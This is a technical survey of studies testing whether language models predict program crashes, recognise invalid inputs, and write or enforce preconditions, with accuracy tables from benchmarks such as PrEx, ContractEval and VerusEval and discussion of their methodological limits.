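Python raises a TypeError or an AttributeError when a value has the wrong type for an operation, as when code adds a number to text or calls `split` on an integer. The first three rows cover errors where the type is right but an item is missing or the content is unsuitable, as in `int("cat")`. GPT-5.2 named about 5% of the wrong-type errors and 30% of the errors in the first three rows. Gemini named 27% and 74%, respectively.

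Models may miss type errors because an operation on the wrong types often suggests an answer. `"3" + 4` raises a TypeError in Python, but "34" looks like a natural result, and it is what JavaScript returns. A missing dictionary key doesn't suggest a value in this way. This can't be the whole explanation, because a list position past the end doesn't suggest a value either, yet GPT-5.2 named only a quarter of the IndexErrors.

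Spiess and colleagues suggest that TypeErrors are hard to predict because they cover so many different faults, from passing the wrong number of arguments to looping over something that isn't a collection. That variety may contribute to the misses, but the models recognised most TypeErrors once the prompt mentioned exceptions. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 named the right exception for 672 of the 834 crashing inputs. Only 476 of the 834 raise something other than a TypeError, so GPT-5.2 must have correctly named at least 196 of the 358 TypeErrors, or 55%. The same calculation for Gemini gives at least 96%.

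Spiess and colleagues also say that telling models to track types did little to help them identify TypeErrors. This holds for GPT-5.2, which gained only about seven correct answers of any kind. But Gemini named 99 TypeErrors without the instruction, and its total rose so much that it must have named at least 207 with it. This supports the earlier suggestion that Gemini had been overlooking type errors.

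### Programs with unfamiliar rules

A model can also miss an error because it assumes that code means what it usually means. This happened in the Django case, where the model mistook `format` for Python's built-in function.

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues tested for this habit in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. Their test, PrEx, gives a model a program and the formal rules of a small language similar to C. One rule, for example, is that dividing by zero causes an error and stops the program. The model has to say whether the program runs successfully and, if not, which numbered rule describes the error.

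The researchers started with 491 valid programs and made five invalid copies of each, with one error per copy:

- a `break` statement, which leaves a loop, placed outside any loop
- a `continue` statement, which skips to a loop's next pass, placed outside any loop
- a division by zero
- a remainder after division by zero
- a variable that the program never declares

They then altered the language in two ways. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so `+` meant subtraction and `*` meant division. Under those rules, `3045 * 0` is an error. In the other, they replaced the familiar symbols with new ones, such as a star for addition.

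The table shows accuracy for the three strongest models with one of the two rule notations tested. An answer on an invalid program counts as correct only if it cites the right rule. The short programs are human-written and have a median length of 19 lines. The long ones come from a random program generator and have a median length of 786 lines.

| Model | Programs | Normal rules (%) | Swapped symbols (%) | New symbols (%) |
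|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | short | 98 | 71 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | long | 90 | 57 | 57 |
| Ministral 3 14B | short | 99 | 78 | 89 |
| Ministral 3 14B | long | 76 | 51 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | short | 97 | 78 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | long | 77 | 44 | 29 |

All three models wrote out their reasoning. They are fairly small open models, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. The lower scores on long programs probably reflect more than length, because randomly generated code also looks unlike anything a person would write.

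Marinov and colleagues conclude that models rely on what they learned in training instead of applying the rules they are given. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B gives the clearest support for this. With the other rule notation, its accuracy on short programs was 99% under normal rules and 98% with new symbols, but only 77% when the meanings of familiar symbols were swapped.

Most models, by contrast, did worse with new symbols than with swapped ones. Across all the models, the median fall on short programs was 19 points with swapped symbols and 32 with new ones. If misleading associations were the main problem, symbols with no associations should have lowered scores less. Many of these models seem to have had trouble applying any unfamiliar rule.

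#### Misses and false alarms in PrEx

The researchers describe "false success", in which a model declares an invalid program valid, as a very frequent mistake. But five in six programs are invalid, so the models had five times as many chances to make this mistake as to declare a valid program invalid.

On the long programs, each of the three models was tested on 4,920 invalid cases and 984 valid ones across all the rule versions. Each made between 372 and 1,484 false-success mistakes (8% to 30% of the invalid cases) and raised between 341 and 453 false alarms (35% to 46% of the valid cases). All three were more likely to reject a valid long program than to accept an invalid one.

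DeepSeek-Qwen 32B made 822 mistakes on a middle set of programs, which a language model had translated from C++. Of these, 695 were false successes, but that is only 14% of the invalid cases. The other 127 could include false alarms on up to 13% of the valid cases, so the error rates on invalid and valid cases may be similar even though the counts are very different.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. They come from the procedure that inserted the errors, and the researchers don't mention running the altered programs to confirm that each one fails. If an error landed in a branch that never runs, a model that answered "success" would be right, but the test would mark it wrong.

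PrEx tests invalid programs rather than invalid inputs. Its programs contain their own numbers and take no input, and some of the errors would occur with any input. For example, Python rejects a stray `break` before it runs any code. The closest parallel to an invalid input is the remainder error, where the procedure can set a variable to zero on one line and divide by it on a later one. A reader has to remember that the variable is zero, as they would with the zero count of an empty list.

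### Finding a fault and explaining it away

In the C tests by Bayer and colleagues, the mistakes were strongly skewed in the other direction. Each of the 500 tasks is to decide whether a program has a given property. There are 100 tasks for each of five properties: the program uses memory safely, never produces a number too large for its type, always finishes, never calls a designated error function, and has no data races (conflicts between parts of a program that run at the same time). In half the tasks for each property, the program violates that property.

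The researchers tested 14 models and examined one run of each in detail. The models missed 1,069 violations, about 31% of the total, and raised 148 false alarms, about 4% of the properties that held. The two counts can be compared directly because there were as many violations as properties that held.

| Model | Correct when the property holds (%) | Correct when there is a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
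| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.9 | 90.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95.8 | 87.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 675B | 97.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 97.5 | 38.7 |

Model size doesn't explain the differences. GPT-OSS 20B found 84% of the violations, far more than Mistral Large 3, which has over thirty times as many parameters.

Longer programs made the models miss more violations but barely affected their accuracy when the property held. In programs of 101 to 400 lines, Mistral Large 3 found only 12.5% of the violations but was right about 98.5% of the properties that held. It seems to have answered that the property held whenever it found no violation. Not every model does this when a program gets too long to follow, since the PrEx models often rejected long valid programs.

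#### The causes of the misses

Bayer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 read the wrong answers and sort them by cause.

| Cause of the missed violation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the case that triggers it | 474 | 44% |
| Found the fault but explained it away | 292 | 27% |
| Reasoned incorrectly | 207 | 19% |
| Confused "can" with "must" | 84 | 8% |
| Barely analysed the program | 12 | 1% |

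The shares are approximate. The researchers read some of the answers themselves but don't report how often they agreed with Claude, which was also one of the 14 models tested.

Devstral 2 123B, for example, explained away a fault in a program that writes 41 bytes into a structure that holds 40. It worked out both sizes correctly, then called the extra byte "acceptable" because it would land in nearby memory that the program could still use. The task was to judge whether every memory access was valid, and a write past the end of the structure is invalid even if the program can use the memory there.

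The demand for a literal value can't explain this mistake, because the prompt told the models to end with "ERROR" if they found a violation. Devstral had found the fault and could have reported it, so allowing that answer evidently doesn't prevent every miss.

#### How much applies to a single input

Most of these tasks are harder than output prediction in one respect, because many of the programs contain a placeholder for an arbitrary value and the model has to find a value that causes a problem. In output prediction, the prompt supplies the input, so the largest cause of misses in the table would mostly disappear. So would the confusion between "can" and "must", where a model notices that a program can finish and concludes that it always will. Together these two causes account for 52% of the misses.

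Incorrect reasoning does carry over, as the following example shows. It is a slightly shortened version of one of the C programs, which calls `f(4)`:

```c
void f(int n) {
    if (n < 3) return;
    n--;
    f(n);
    reach_error();
}
```

The call `f(4)` lowers n to 3 and calls `f(3)`, which lowers its own n to 2 and calls `f(2)`. `f(2)` returns immediately, and `f(3)` continues to its next line, which calls the error function. Ministral 3 8B answered that the program never reaches that line, apparently because it assumed that the whole program ends when the innermost call returns. The mistake concerns one concrete input, and a model could just as easily make it with a Python program.

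It is less clear how far models would also explain away faults that crash a program. Of the 292 cases, 217 involve memory, oversized numbers or data races, and a C program can often keep running after such a fault with no visible error. Devstral may even have been right that the extra byte would do no harm in practice. Its mistake is closer to approving an input that a program silently accepts than to predicting a normal result for an input that crashes the program.

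The 31% miss rate is therefore not an estimate of how often models would miss crashing inputs.

### Training on records of bugs

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, but it can't help a model that fails to detect the error. Bayer and colleagues tried to improve the model itself, using a method called symbolic execution. A symbolic execution tool treats the input as an unknown instead of running the program on one specific input. It explores the paths through the program and records the conditions that lead to each one.

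They ran a tool named Soteria on about a million C files and got roughly 34,000 usable traces. They kept the 3,208 in which Soteria had proved that an error occurs whatever the input. They then trained Qwen3-8B for about ten minutes on eight GPUs to predict the text of these traces.

The table shows how different versions of the model did on the C tasks, counting unreadable answers as wrong.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Property holds (%) | Violation (%) | Average (%) |
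|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without reasoning | 90.7 | 49.4 | 70 |
| Original, with reasoning | 85.4 | 48.0 | 67 |
| Trained on the bug traces, without reasoning | 80.0 | 56.7 | 68 |
| Trained on the bug traces, with reasoning | 78.0 | 67.3 | 73 |
| Trained on the same C files without traces, without reasoning | 87.4 | 40.2 | 64 |
| Trained on all the traces, without reasoning | 83.8 | 39.9 | 62 |

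Training and reasoning together raised the share of violations found by 17.9 points, but neither did much alone. Training without reasoning raised that share by 7 points but lowered accuracy on properties that held by 11 points, so the model was reporting more violations without getting better at telling the two cases apart.

With reasoning, accuracy on properties that held appeared to fall because some answers ran out of space and were unreadable, as explained earlier. Among readable answers, accuracy on violations rose from 50.8% to 77.1%, while accuracy on properties that held barely changed. This is good evidence that the trained model was better at detecting errors.

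A user would still notice the missing answers. The trained model gave no usable verdict on 13.4% of the tasks, compared with 1.6% for the original model without reasoning. Tripling the space for its answers raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 points.

One test program suggests what the model learned. It fills an array of 1,024 numbers and then searches for the first zero. The search loop reads the number at position i before checking whether i is past the end. If the array contains no zero, the program reads position 1,024, although the last valid position is 1,023. The original model called the accesses safe in all eight of its runs, while the trained model found the invalid read in all four of its runs.

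The training also seems to have helped with kinds of error that Soteria doesn't check. With reasoning, the trained model found 94.5% of the programs that might never finish, compared with 78.5% for the original model without reasoning. The gains for data races and calls to the error function were smaller and could have been due to chance.

Using a larger model had a bigger effect. Qwen3-32B with reasoning and no extra training averaged 86.5%. Bayer and colleagues trained only the 8B model on the traces, so their results don't show whether a model that already finds most violations would benefit. They also didn't test whether the training helps with output prediction.

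### Training on program runs

Training on ordinary program runs is closer to output prediction, because each run follows one concrete input. *CWM* (2025) describes Code World Model, an open 32-billion-parameter model that Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team trained this way. The team traced more than 120 million Python functions, recording the local variables as each line ran.

These traces record four kinds of step: entering a function, moving to a new line, returning a value and raising an exception. The trace for `average([])` would show the function being entered with an empty list, then the line with the division, then a ZeroDivisionError in place of a return value. A model trained on such traces has a standard way to represent a crash, which CRUXEval's answer format lacks.

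Whether it uses that ability reliably is another matter. The model scored 94.3% on CRUXEval's output questions, but none of those inputs crash.

Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained this model further to imitate a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer pause a program and jump to a chosen point. One command jumps to the end of the program and reports the outcome as "normal", "error" or "never" (an endless loop). A test with invalid inputs needs almost exactly these three labels.

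But Beck and colleagues give no separate accuracy for these endings. Their models usually predicted the next kind of step and the next line correctly, and made most of their mistakes in the values of variables and in what a step returned or raised. Those results combine exceptions with much more common steps, so a model could score well while missing many exceptions. On CRUXEval, the debugger model predicted 83.2% of outputs correctly.

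Following a program line by line also has weaknesses, as *Debugging code world models* shows for Meta's model. Writing down the variables after every line takes a lot of space, and some traces hit the length limit before the program finished. If the model didn't recognise that a loop was endless, its trace would always hit the limit, and the tester would get an unreadable answer instead of "never finishes".

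Text was the other main weakness. Questions with text outputs made up 46% of CRUXEval but 73% of the wrong answers, not counting traces that ran out of space. When the researcher chained five simple operations together, the model got every answer right for numbers, lists and other non-text data, but only 25% right for text. This is probably because language models read text in chunks of several characters, and the same characters can fall into different chunks depending on what surrounds them.

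In one case, the model was searching a string for a sequence that wasn't there. Python's `rfind` returns −1 when a search fails, but the model reported a match. The similar `rindex` raises a ValueError when a search fails, so the same misreading would have led the model to invent an output instead of reporting the error. Training on traces could therefore leave a model prone to missing errors that depend on the exact characters in a string.

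The model also sometimes miscopied the next line of the program during long runs. When the researcher supplied the correct line at each step, the model still tracked the variables correctly in 90% of 128-step runs. Miscopying is a particular problem for inputs that crash the program, because the miscopied line could be the one that crashes.

### Supplying computed results

A tester can help a model while it works instead of training it. Abdollahi and colleagues tried this on computation errors, which had caused nearly half the failures on valid inputs. Supplying the model with reliable intermediate results corrected 58% of these errors.

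The 58% result is encouraging, but the method may prevent a smaller share of such errors in normal use. The experiment started from answers that were already wrong, and some of them would probably have come out right on a second attempt without help. It also didn't test whether the extra information would make correct answers wrong.

The experiment also did not cover invalid inputs. A calculator would help with some of them. If a model used it to divide 0 by 0 while tracing `average([])`, the calculator would report the error. It would not help with `parse_music`, where the fault is a missing dictionary entry and no arithmetic is involved. The model also has to send the calculator the right calculation. If it fills in 0 as the average of an empty list, it may never send the division.

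### Running the program

The surest way to find out whether an input crashes a program is to run it. This avoids both miscalculations and mistakes about how the language works. In the Django case, a run would have raised the AttributeError regardless of any mistake the model made about `format`.

However, an agent might not choose to run the code. Meta's team found that its coding agent ran tests in 57% of its attempts at the start of one training stage and in 74% after 4,000 training steps. Training can evidently encourage testing, but even then the agent ran no tests in about a quarter of its attempts.

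Running the code can also be impractical for a large project and impossible for a fragment too incomplete to run. Beck and colleagues give such incomplete programs as one reason to want a model that can predict execution.

Even a perfect run doesn't reveal that a program has silently accepted an invalid input. For example, `average({2: "a", 4: "b"})` returns 3, with no sign that anything is wrong. An agent that relies on this result could become more confident that such inputs are valid. Similarly, in C, the 41-byte write may finish without a crash.

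Running the program would expose these inputs only if the code also checked its own precondition, and someone has to write that check.

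## Testing whether models can state or enforce the precondition

To write such a check, a model has to identify which inputs the program allows, and output prediction doesn't test this. A model can correctly predict 3 for `average({2: "a", 4: "b"})` whether or not it recognises that the function is meant for lists. Correctly predicting an error doesn't show this either, because a model that predicts a ZeroDivisionError for `[]` may treat the empty list as invalid or as a valid input that exposes a bug in the function.

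A tester could ask the model whether each input is allowed, but the question draws attention to anything odd about that input, and the model has a 50% chance of guessing right. Two more demanding tests require the model to write the precondition or to write a program that rejects invalid input.

### Writing the precondition

The tester shows the model a function, or just its description, and asks for a second function that returns True for every allowed input and False for everything else. For the averaging function, a good answer would be:

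```python
def allowed(numbers):
    return (isinstance(numbers, list)
            and len(numbers) > 0
            and all(isinstance(n, (int, float)) for n in numbers))
```

The tester then runs this function on inputs whose labels are already known. Misu and colleagues define one measure for each of the two ways in which a precondition can be wrong:

- PreCorr = valid inputs that the precondition admits / all valid inputs tested
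- PreComp = invalid inputs that the precondition rejects / all invalid inputs tested

Suppose the valid inputs are [2, 4], [5], [0, 0] and [-1, 1.5], and the invalid ones are [], "cat", ["a", "b"] and {2: "a", 4: "b"}. Five possible preconditions would score as follows:

| The precondition allows | Valid inputs admitted | Invalid inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| a non-empty list of numbers | 4/4 = 100% | 4/4 = 100% |
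| a list of at least two numbers | 3/4 = 75% | 4/4 = 100% |
| anything with at least one item | 4/4 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| anything | 4/4 = 100% | 0/4 = 0% |
| nothing | 0/4 = 0% | 4/4 = 100% |

A model that scores 100% on both valid and invalid inputs can state the condition, at least as far as these eight inputs can test. It might still make up an output when asked only for a prediction. A low score on invalid inputs means that the model left out a condition or accepted an input because the program can handle it. A low score on valid inputs means that the model added a condition that doesn't belong.

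The last two rows show why a test needs both measures, and the case in the last row occurs in practice. Houdini, an older tool that builds contracts from templates without a language model, tends to accumulate conditions that contradict one another. Misu and colleagues examined the Houdini contracts that included a postcondition (a requirement on the output) and had passed a verifier (a tool that tries to prove that a program meets its contract). In 91% of these, the precondition rejected every valid input, a failure that a test using only invalid inputs would miss.

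Papers name these measures inconsistently. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calls a precondition "sound" if it admits every valid input. In the contract-inference study below, a contract can be sound only if it admits no invalid input. It's safer to report the two shares in plain words.

#### Inputs that the program accepts silently

The scores also depend on how the tester labels the inputs. Misu and colleagues label them by whether the reference program fails, so an invalid input that the program silently accepts is labelled valid. For example, if a Java averaging function returns NaN for an empty list, the empty list counts as valid. A model that sensibly requires a non-empty list would then lose marks for being too strict.

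A test of silent acceptance has to take its labels from a written contract, such as those in HumanEval+. The model also needs some source for the condition other than the code. If it sees only the two lines of `average`, it has no indication that a dictionary is invalid and may just describe what the code accepts. Running the test with and without the function's description would show whether the model can infer a condition or only repeat one.

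### How well models write preconditions

Richter and Wehrheim (2025) showed in *Beyond Postconditions* how much it matters whether a prompt asks for preconditions. They gave GPT-5 Chat, GPT-4o and CodeQwen 2.5 the first lines and descriptions of the 164 HumanEval+ functions, without the code. One prompt, from an earlier method called nl2postcond, asked only for a postcondition, and the other asked for preconditions as well. Each model wrote ten contracts per function with each prompt.

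A checking tool called CrossHair then spent up to 60 seconds on each contract. It searched for an input that the model's contract accepted but HumanEval+'s contract rejected, or a valid input on which the correct program violated the model's postcondition. If it found neither, the contract counted as sound.

| | Postconditions only (%) | Preconditions too (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound because they admit invalid inputs, range across models | 75.8–82.0 | 10.4–12.4 |
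| Sound, GPT-5 Chat | 13.0 | 81.1 |
| Sound, GPT-4o | 13.4 | 72.8 |
| Sound, CodeQwen 2.5 | 11.5 | 66.7 |

The models were never asked for preconditions, so the 75.8% to 82.0% doesn't show that they were ignorant of them. Most of the apparent failure disappeared once the prompt had a place for the answer, as it did with the exception wording for crashing inputs.

The 10% to 12% figure is a better estimate of how often these models get a precondition wrong in this direction. It could be too low, because CrossHair may miss a bad input in 60 seconds and the models may have seen some of HumanEval+'s contracts, which have been public since 2023. A contract that admitted no inputs would also count as sound, but that can't have been the usual case. The sound contracts let CrossHair expose 69% to 74% of a large set of faulty programs, and it couldn't expose any with a contract that admits no inputs.

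When the contract for a function that finds a number's largest prime factor left out the precondition, CrossHair reported a bug at n = 1, an input the function was not meant to handle. On a separate set of 31 real bugs, CrossHair found 14 with the fuller contracts and 3 to 5 with postconditions alone.

#### Results from Rust and Java

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts that five models wrote for 762 functions in the programming language Rust. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, are no longer among the strongest. On average, contracts that passed the Verus verifier correctly handled 91% of valid inputs and their outputs and rejected 96% of wrong outputs, but only 77% of invalid inputs.

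Passing the verifier made little difference to how well contracts rejected invalid inputs, as those that failed the proof still rejected 68% of them. The verifier checks only that the program meets the contract the model wrote, so a contract that admits an invalid input will still pass if the program can handle that input.

The 77% figure is rough because a crash also counted as a rejection, even if the precondition had let the input through, and a check that Verus couldn't decide counted as a failure. A looser precondition also isn't always a mistake, since the reference contract may exclude inputs that the program handles correctly.

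Still, when the models get a precondition wrong, they seem to make it too loose more often than too strict. For 51% of the contracts that Verus couldn't match to the reference, it failed to prove that the precondition was at least as strict as the reference's, and for 16% it failed to prove that the precondition was no stricter.

By contrast, Ye and colleagues found that models had more trouble with postconditions than with preconditions. They had rewritten the short task descriptions to spell out each input and its type, which may have helped the models with the preconditions.

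Misu and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex. On a set of 120 Java methods, its precondition accepted at least three-quarters of the valid inputs for 72% of methods. It rejected at least three-quarters of the invalid inputs for 78% of the methods that had invalid inputs. On a second set, the figures were 50% and 57%. All four figures are low estimates because only contracts that passed the verifier got credit, and 12% of methods in the first set and 26% in the second had no contract that passed.

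When Codex was shown its scores on a separate group of inputs while it worked, its precondition figures rose to 84% and 85% on the first set and to 60% and 64% on the second. With the same feedback, three of the four figures for Anthropic's Claude Code fell and the fourth stayed the same, probably because fewer of its contracts passed the verifier.

#### Choosing inputs that expose a missing condition

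A test can also fail to detect that a precondition is too loose. Wang, Jiang and colleagues took contracts that matched the reference and changed the preconditions in known ways. Tests with valid inputs detected 391 of the 394 preconditions they had made stricter, but tests with invalid inputs detected only 46 of the 62 they had loosened.

The tests missed the loosened preconditions when the remaining conditions still rejected every invalid input. In one task, the researchers deleted the requirement that N be greater than zero, but every invalid input also broke a second requirement and was still rejected. The same would happen with `average` if the only empty input were "", an empty piece of text. A precondition that didn't require at least one item would still reject "" because it isn't a list. This is another reason for each invalid input to break just one condition where possible, as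 [] does.

A tester can also search for inputs after seeing the model's answer. In *LLMs and Fuzzing in Tandem* (2025), a model writes the precondition as a Java method, and a fuzzer (a tool that tries large numbers of generated inputs) looks for invalid inputs that the method accepts. The model then revises the method using those inputs. A tester should score the first version, which the model writes without this help.

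### Writing a program that rejects bad input

In the second test, the model writes the whole program and the tester runs it on invalid inputs. Lim and colleagues built ContractEval for this purpose (final version in *Findings of ACL 2026*). It has 364 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a similar collection of short Python problems.

First, o4-mini translated the assertions in each contract into logical constraints. A constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, then looked for inputs that break some of the assertions and satisfy the others. For a contract with n assertions, it tried all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations in which at least one assertion is broken.

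The contract for the cone function has four assertions: the radius is a number, the height is a number, and each is above zero. These can be violated in 15 combinations, but only 8 are possible, because a radius or height that isn't a number can't be above zero either. The researchers then filter out inputs that cause ordinary crashes, such as text and lists. Three combinations remain: a radius of zero or less, a height of zero or less, or both.

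The solver made the violations more precise. The assertions o4-mini meant to break and the ones it actually broke overlapped by 73% on average when it wrote invalid inputs directly, and by 85% with the solver.

Lim and colleagues tested five open models. With the original task descriptions, the models solved 75% to 82% of the tasks as judged by ordinary tests, but their programs rejected none of the invalid inputs. When the prompt stated the contract, the programs rejected 23% to 41% of them.

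The January 2026 preprint breaks these results down by model and adds a third prompt. This prompt also contains a few violating inputs, each shown with an AssertionError as its result. Each table cell gives the percentage of tasks solved, followed by the percentage of invalid inputs rejected.

| Model | Original description | Contract stated | Contract and violating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 81 / 0 | 73 / 27 | 71 / 53 |
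| Gemma 3 12B | 82 / 0 | 75 / 23 | 70 / 49 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 75 / 0 | 71 / 41 | 73 / 51 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 76 / 0 | 71 / 38 | 73 / 51 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75 / 0 | 71 / 24 | 70 / 52 |

All five are small models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, so the best current models may do much better.

One task shows what the examples add. Its description says that the first input must be a non-empty string and the second a string of length one. DeepSeek-R1 wrote checks for both lengths but none for the types, apparently treating "string" as background information. After seeing examples such as `remove_Occ(2.0, 3.0)`, it checked the types as well. (That example is an odd choice. No ordinary program for removing characters from text can run on the number 2.0, so the filter should have discarded it.)

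Examples don't seem to work by themselves. In a preliminary experiment by Lim and colleagues, a prompt that included violating examples but didn't state the contract produced no rejections.

Asking for checks also made the programs slightly less likely to solve the task. The average share of tasks solved fell from 78% to 72% when the prompt stated the contract, and to 71% with the examples. In one task, the program had to square or cube the numbers at certain positions in a list, then add up the list. With the examples in the prompt, the model wrote a program that included the checks but did not square the numbers at positions 0 and 12.

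Even among programs that passed every ordinary test, those written with the examples rejected only 54% to 62% of invalid inputs, so poor programming doesn't explain the missing checks.

Lim and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step, which mostly made their results worse. The two Phi-4 models' scores fell to almost zero on both measures. The researchers conclude that this kind of prompt doesn't suit the task, but they had limited responses to 2,048 tokens (a token is a short chunk of text). Reasoning models can easily use that many before writing any code, so many of these answers may have been cut off.

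### Whose job is it to check?

Treating a missing check as a failure is open to a serious objection. A contract usually makes the caller (the code or person that uses the program) responsible for meeting the precondition, and any behaviour is acceptable if the caller doesn't meet it. Richter and Wehrheim note that Python programmers seldom validate inputs and expect the user to respect the function's assumptions. Liu and colleagues, who wrote the contracts that ContractEval uses, considered it unreasonable to judge generated code on inputs that violate those contracts.

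This objection seems right about the original descriptions, which didn't ask for checks. The 0% result shows that the models don't add checks unprompted, and a good programmer might not either.

ContractEval also includes rewritten descriptions that state the contract explicitly, and with these the models still rejected fewer than half of the invalid inputs. But stating a contract isn't quite the same as asking for it to be enforced. Lim and colleagues' description of the string task says what the inputs "must be", but not that the program should raise an error if they aren't. A model could reasonably take this to mean that the caller will supply only valid inputs.

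The violating examples remove most of this doubt, because they show the error that the program should raise. Even with these examples, the programs accept about half of the invalid inputs, which is the best evidence that these models have trouble enforcing a contract.

The scoring may also be too strict about the form of the error. Lim and colleagues define rejection as an AssertionError, although they mention "an explicit rejection" when they explain the score. Python programmers more often raise a ValueError for a bad argument, and it isn't clear whether that would count. A tester can avoid both problems by asking for a ValueError whenever an input breaks the stated conditions and accepting any deliberate error.

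A model that passes such a test can turn a stated condition into a working check, but it may still be unable to work out an unstated condition. If it fails, it may not have understood the condition, may have considered the check unnecessary, or may have written the check incorrectly. The precondition-writing test helps to distinguish between these explanations.

### Using the tests together

A tester can find out where a model goes wrong by giving it all three tasks for the same function: predicting outputs, writing the precondition and writing the program with checks. HumanEval+ suits this because it supplies a description, a reference program and a contract for every function. As before, each question needs its own session.

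For the averaging function, the results might point to these problems:

| What the model does | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Predicts 4 for [2, 4] | It has trouble following the code, so its other predictions say little about preconditions |
| Writes the right precondition but predicts 0 for [] | It knows the condition but doesn't use it when predicting, or it misses the division by zero |
| Predicts the ZeroDivisionError but writes a precondition that admits [] | It can follow the code to the crash but may regard the crash as a bug |
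| Writes the right precondition but predicts a TypeError for {2: "a", 4: "b"} | It assumes that the program enforces its precondition |
| Writes the right precondition but a program without checks | It sees checking as the caller's job, or it overlooked the instruction |
| Predicts 3 for the dictionary, and accepts it in both its precondition and its program | It doesn't know that the input has to be a list |

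A single wrong answer may be a slip, so the tester would have to count how often each pattern occurs over many functions. None of the studies in this section also asked its models to predict outputs, so nobody has measured how common the patterns are.

Testing some of the explanations requires a follow-up question. If the model writes the right precondition but predicts 0 for [], the tester can repeat the prediction with the model's own precondition in the prompt. If the model then reports the error, it probably failed to apply the precondition the first time. If it still answers 0, the tester can ask it for the result of 0 / 0 in Python. A model that answers this correctly can apply the division rule in isolation, but didn't reach or recognise the division while following the function.
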